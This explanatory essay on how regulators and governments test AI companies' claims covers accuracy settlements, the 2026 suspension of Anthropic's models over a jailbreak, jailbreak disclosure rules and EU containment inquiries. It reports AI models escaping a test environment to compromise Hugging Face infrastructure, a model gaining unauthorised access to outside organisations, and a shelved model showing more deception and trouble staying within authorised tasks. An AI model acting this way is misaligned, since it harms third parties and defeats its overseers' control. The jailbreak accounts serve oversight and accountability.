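Authorities that challenge companies' claims about AI products have usually found that the companies lacked evidence or had tested the products on easier cases than their customers faced. In 2026 governments also began to challenge the safeguards on the most capable models. The United States forced Anthropic to withdraw two models after a report of a jailbreak, and the European Commission questioned Anthropic and OpenAI about agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. Authorities can demand evidence that a hired auditor might never see, but they can keep that evidence secret.

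### Four accuracy claims that failed

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model makes up. Paxton's office concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain in its marketing how it defines and calculates any such figure.

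A hospital would have needed that explanation to understand the number, because its meaning depends on which errors Pieces counted as severe and whether the 100,000 were summaries or single statements. If a summary contains 50 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements means one in every 2,000 summaries. Testing the claim would also have taken about 25,000 hours, because by the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries, at five minutes each, and find no severe errors.

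In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Evolv, which sells AI scanners that look for weapons at the entrances to schools and stadiums. The FTC alleged that Evolv had misled customers by claiming that the scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless items. According to its complaint, a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and someone then used it to stab a student. The school raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv had in effect promised a high detection rate with few false alarms, but the school couldn't get both at any setting it tried. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing and had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

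In 2025, the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised that its software was 98% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC cited independent testing that put the accuracy at 53% on general-purpose text, little better than chance. It alleged that the underlying model worked well only on academic writing, although Workado sold the product for all kinds of text. A jailbreak filter tested only on plainly worded requests could likewise be less accurate in use than in testing.

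In January 2025 the FTC also finalised an order against IntelliVision, which had claimed that nobody could fool its facial-recognition software with a photo or video. The FTC objected that the company lacked adequate evidence. American consumer law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so the FTC did not need to find anyone who had fooled the software. A board could apply the same rule to the figures its managers present, which consumer-protection authorities would not normally check.

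### How a jailbreak report took two models offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 publicly on 9 June 2026 and gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that testers from the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a narrower way to bypass them.

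Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another matter, and then spoke to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

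The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy them, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

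### What evidence did the two sides exchange?

Officials and Anthropic disagree on almost every important point. The officials' accounts below, several of them anonymous, come from Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) and the website We Got This Covered.

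| Subject | US officials and advisers | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| The launch | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and launched anyway | The government had explicitly approved the launch |
| What Amazon's method unlocked | The full cyber abilities of the stronger model | A few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models also find |
| Anthropic's response | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | The company never refused, and officials gave it no details |
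| Evidence | The National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings | By 12 June the government had given only verbal evidence |

Anthropic later tested its claim about what the method unlocked and reported that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions that people defending software normally ask.

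This is good evidence that the answers Amazon got were not especially dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the method itself is not dangerous, because the same method might get Fable to find flaws in other software that weaker models would miss. Testers could check by planting flaws that only Mythos can find, running Amazon's method on Fable with its safeguards on, and counting how many Fable finds. Anthropic's account describes no such test, and officials have not cited one in public.

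The government has disclosed even less about its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks", S&P Global (2026) reported. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

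Strong safeguards can still let through something a government finds unacceptable, and CAISI may have reached its view only after the withdrawal. But neither side could point to a published standard for how strong the safeguards had to be. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible at present. Any model with a single narrow jailbreak would fail that requirement.

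### What the new classifier changed

Lutnick let an approved group of organisations resume using Mythos on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with the new classifier described earlier, which blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases.

When that classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and write the same exploit demonstration. For those tasks, the 99% figure therefore shows that Fable no longer does the work, but not that an attacker gets less help. The classifier may still reduce risk where Fable would have found something that Opus 4.8 couldn't, but Anthropic has not published a measurement of that.

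Anthropic also did not report how often the original safeguards had blocked the method, so readers can't tell how much the new classifier improved on them. Nor did it report the new classifier's false positive rate. Some users complained within days that Fable's performance had worsened, according to *Fable's return and fallout*.

The lifting of the controls also does not show that the classifier fixed what had worried officials, who may have had other reasons for imposing them. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports fears about who had obtained Mythos. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls even before Fable's launch, according to reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed Anthropic's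 commitments to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke those commitments. None of the published commitments specifies how well the safeguards must perform.

The government has since been just as secretive about the rules for other developers. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote in October that the government had still not released its voluntary framework for testing models before launch, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but argued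 that the threat of similar treatment had made the framework voluntary in name only. Two weeks after Anthropic's withdrawal, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If a board hears only that the government has cleared a model, it can't know which tests the model passed.

### The European Commission's questions

The European inquiries concern containment, the controls that keep a model inside its test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that OpenAI disclosed this to the European Commission's AI Office and the public. In a separate incident that summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

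The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. A regulator that could only read system cards would have seen only what the companies chose to include.

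On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that formal proceedings could open that month but that the decision might slip into January. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law.

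Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. Some argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could examine the safeguards on a model that a bank buys but might have no say over how a developer contains a more dangerous model still in testing.

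### Why companies' own figures tend to flatter them

A company can usually choose among several truthful measures, and it has a reason to publish the most flattering one. Workado could have reported accuracy on ordinary web pages. During the June dispute, Anthropic cited the thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak, while officials cited one jailbreak. Both facts can be true, but neither measures how much more harm attackers could do with Fable than without it.

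Companies also rate the severity of their own flaws. Anthropic judged the Amazon method to be minor when it had a great deal to lose from any other conclusion, and it then led the drafting of the severity scale it would use for later cases. Its comparison with weaker models supports its judgement. The government was not neutral either, because it was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of the company's models.

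Outside researchers could provide a check, but companies restrict what they may publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report a jailbreak related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher must first be accepted onto a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars researchers from disclosing even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents. It is also unclear under the agreements whether a researcher may warn a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model.

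Other developers, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), make reporting harder still by excluding jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, in which a record of a known danger could help prove negligence.

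Because of these restrictions, a lack of public jailbreaks is weak evidence that a safeguard is strong. If ten researchers each found a universal jailbreak under a non-disclosure agreement, the public count would still be zero. A board told that nobody has published a jailbreak should ask how many people have reported one privately and how long the company took to fix each one.

Some secrecy is justified, but researchers could reveal that they had found a jailbreak, without publishing the prompts and answers, once the developer had fixed it or a set period had passed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend this, along with published grading rules and appeals to an independent expert. In the longer term, they want a clearinghouse to receive reports and alert every affected developer, as a similar body has done for software flaws since 1988. They have an interest in the outcome, since Barton-Cooper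 reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

Pressure from an authority seems to have improved the reporting of cyber jailbreaks. After the June withdrawal, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable that does not require a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish their findings after agreeing the timing with the company, and they may tell other affected developers. The programme pays nothing, and the one for weapons-related jailbreaks remains closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. The timing makes this plausible, but a leaked weapons jailbreak could also do more lasting damage, which would be a legitimate reason for tighter rules.

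### When OpenAI's own tests stopped a release

Companies sometimes act on poor test results without a challenge from an authority. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

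The decision is stronger evidence that OpenAI takes its tests seriously than a statement that it runs them, because delaying a model is expensive when competitors are releasing theirs. It also shows that OpenAI had a standard a model could fail, but not how demanding that standard was, and OpenAI was still judging its own model.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A director would need both models' results on the same tests, and the pass marks OpenAI had set beforehand, to know whether the model had improved or the company had relaxed its standard. Directors of any company that uses AI can ask their managers when a test result last delayed or stopped a release, and what that result was.
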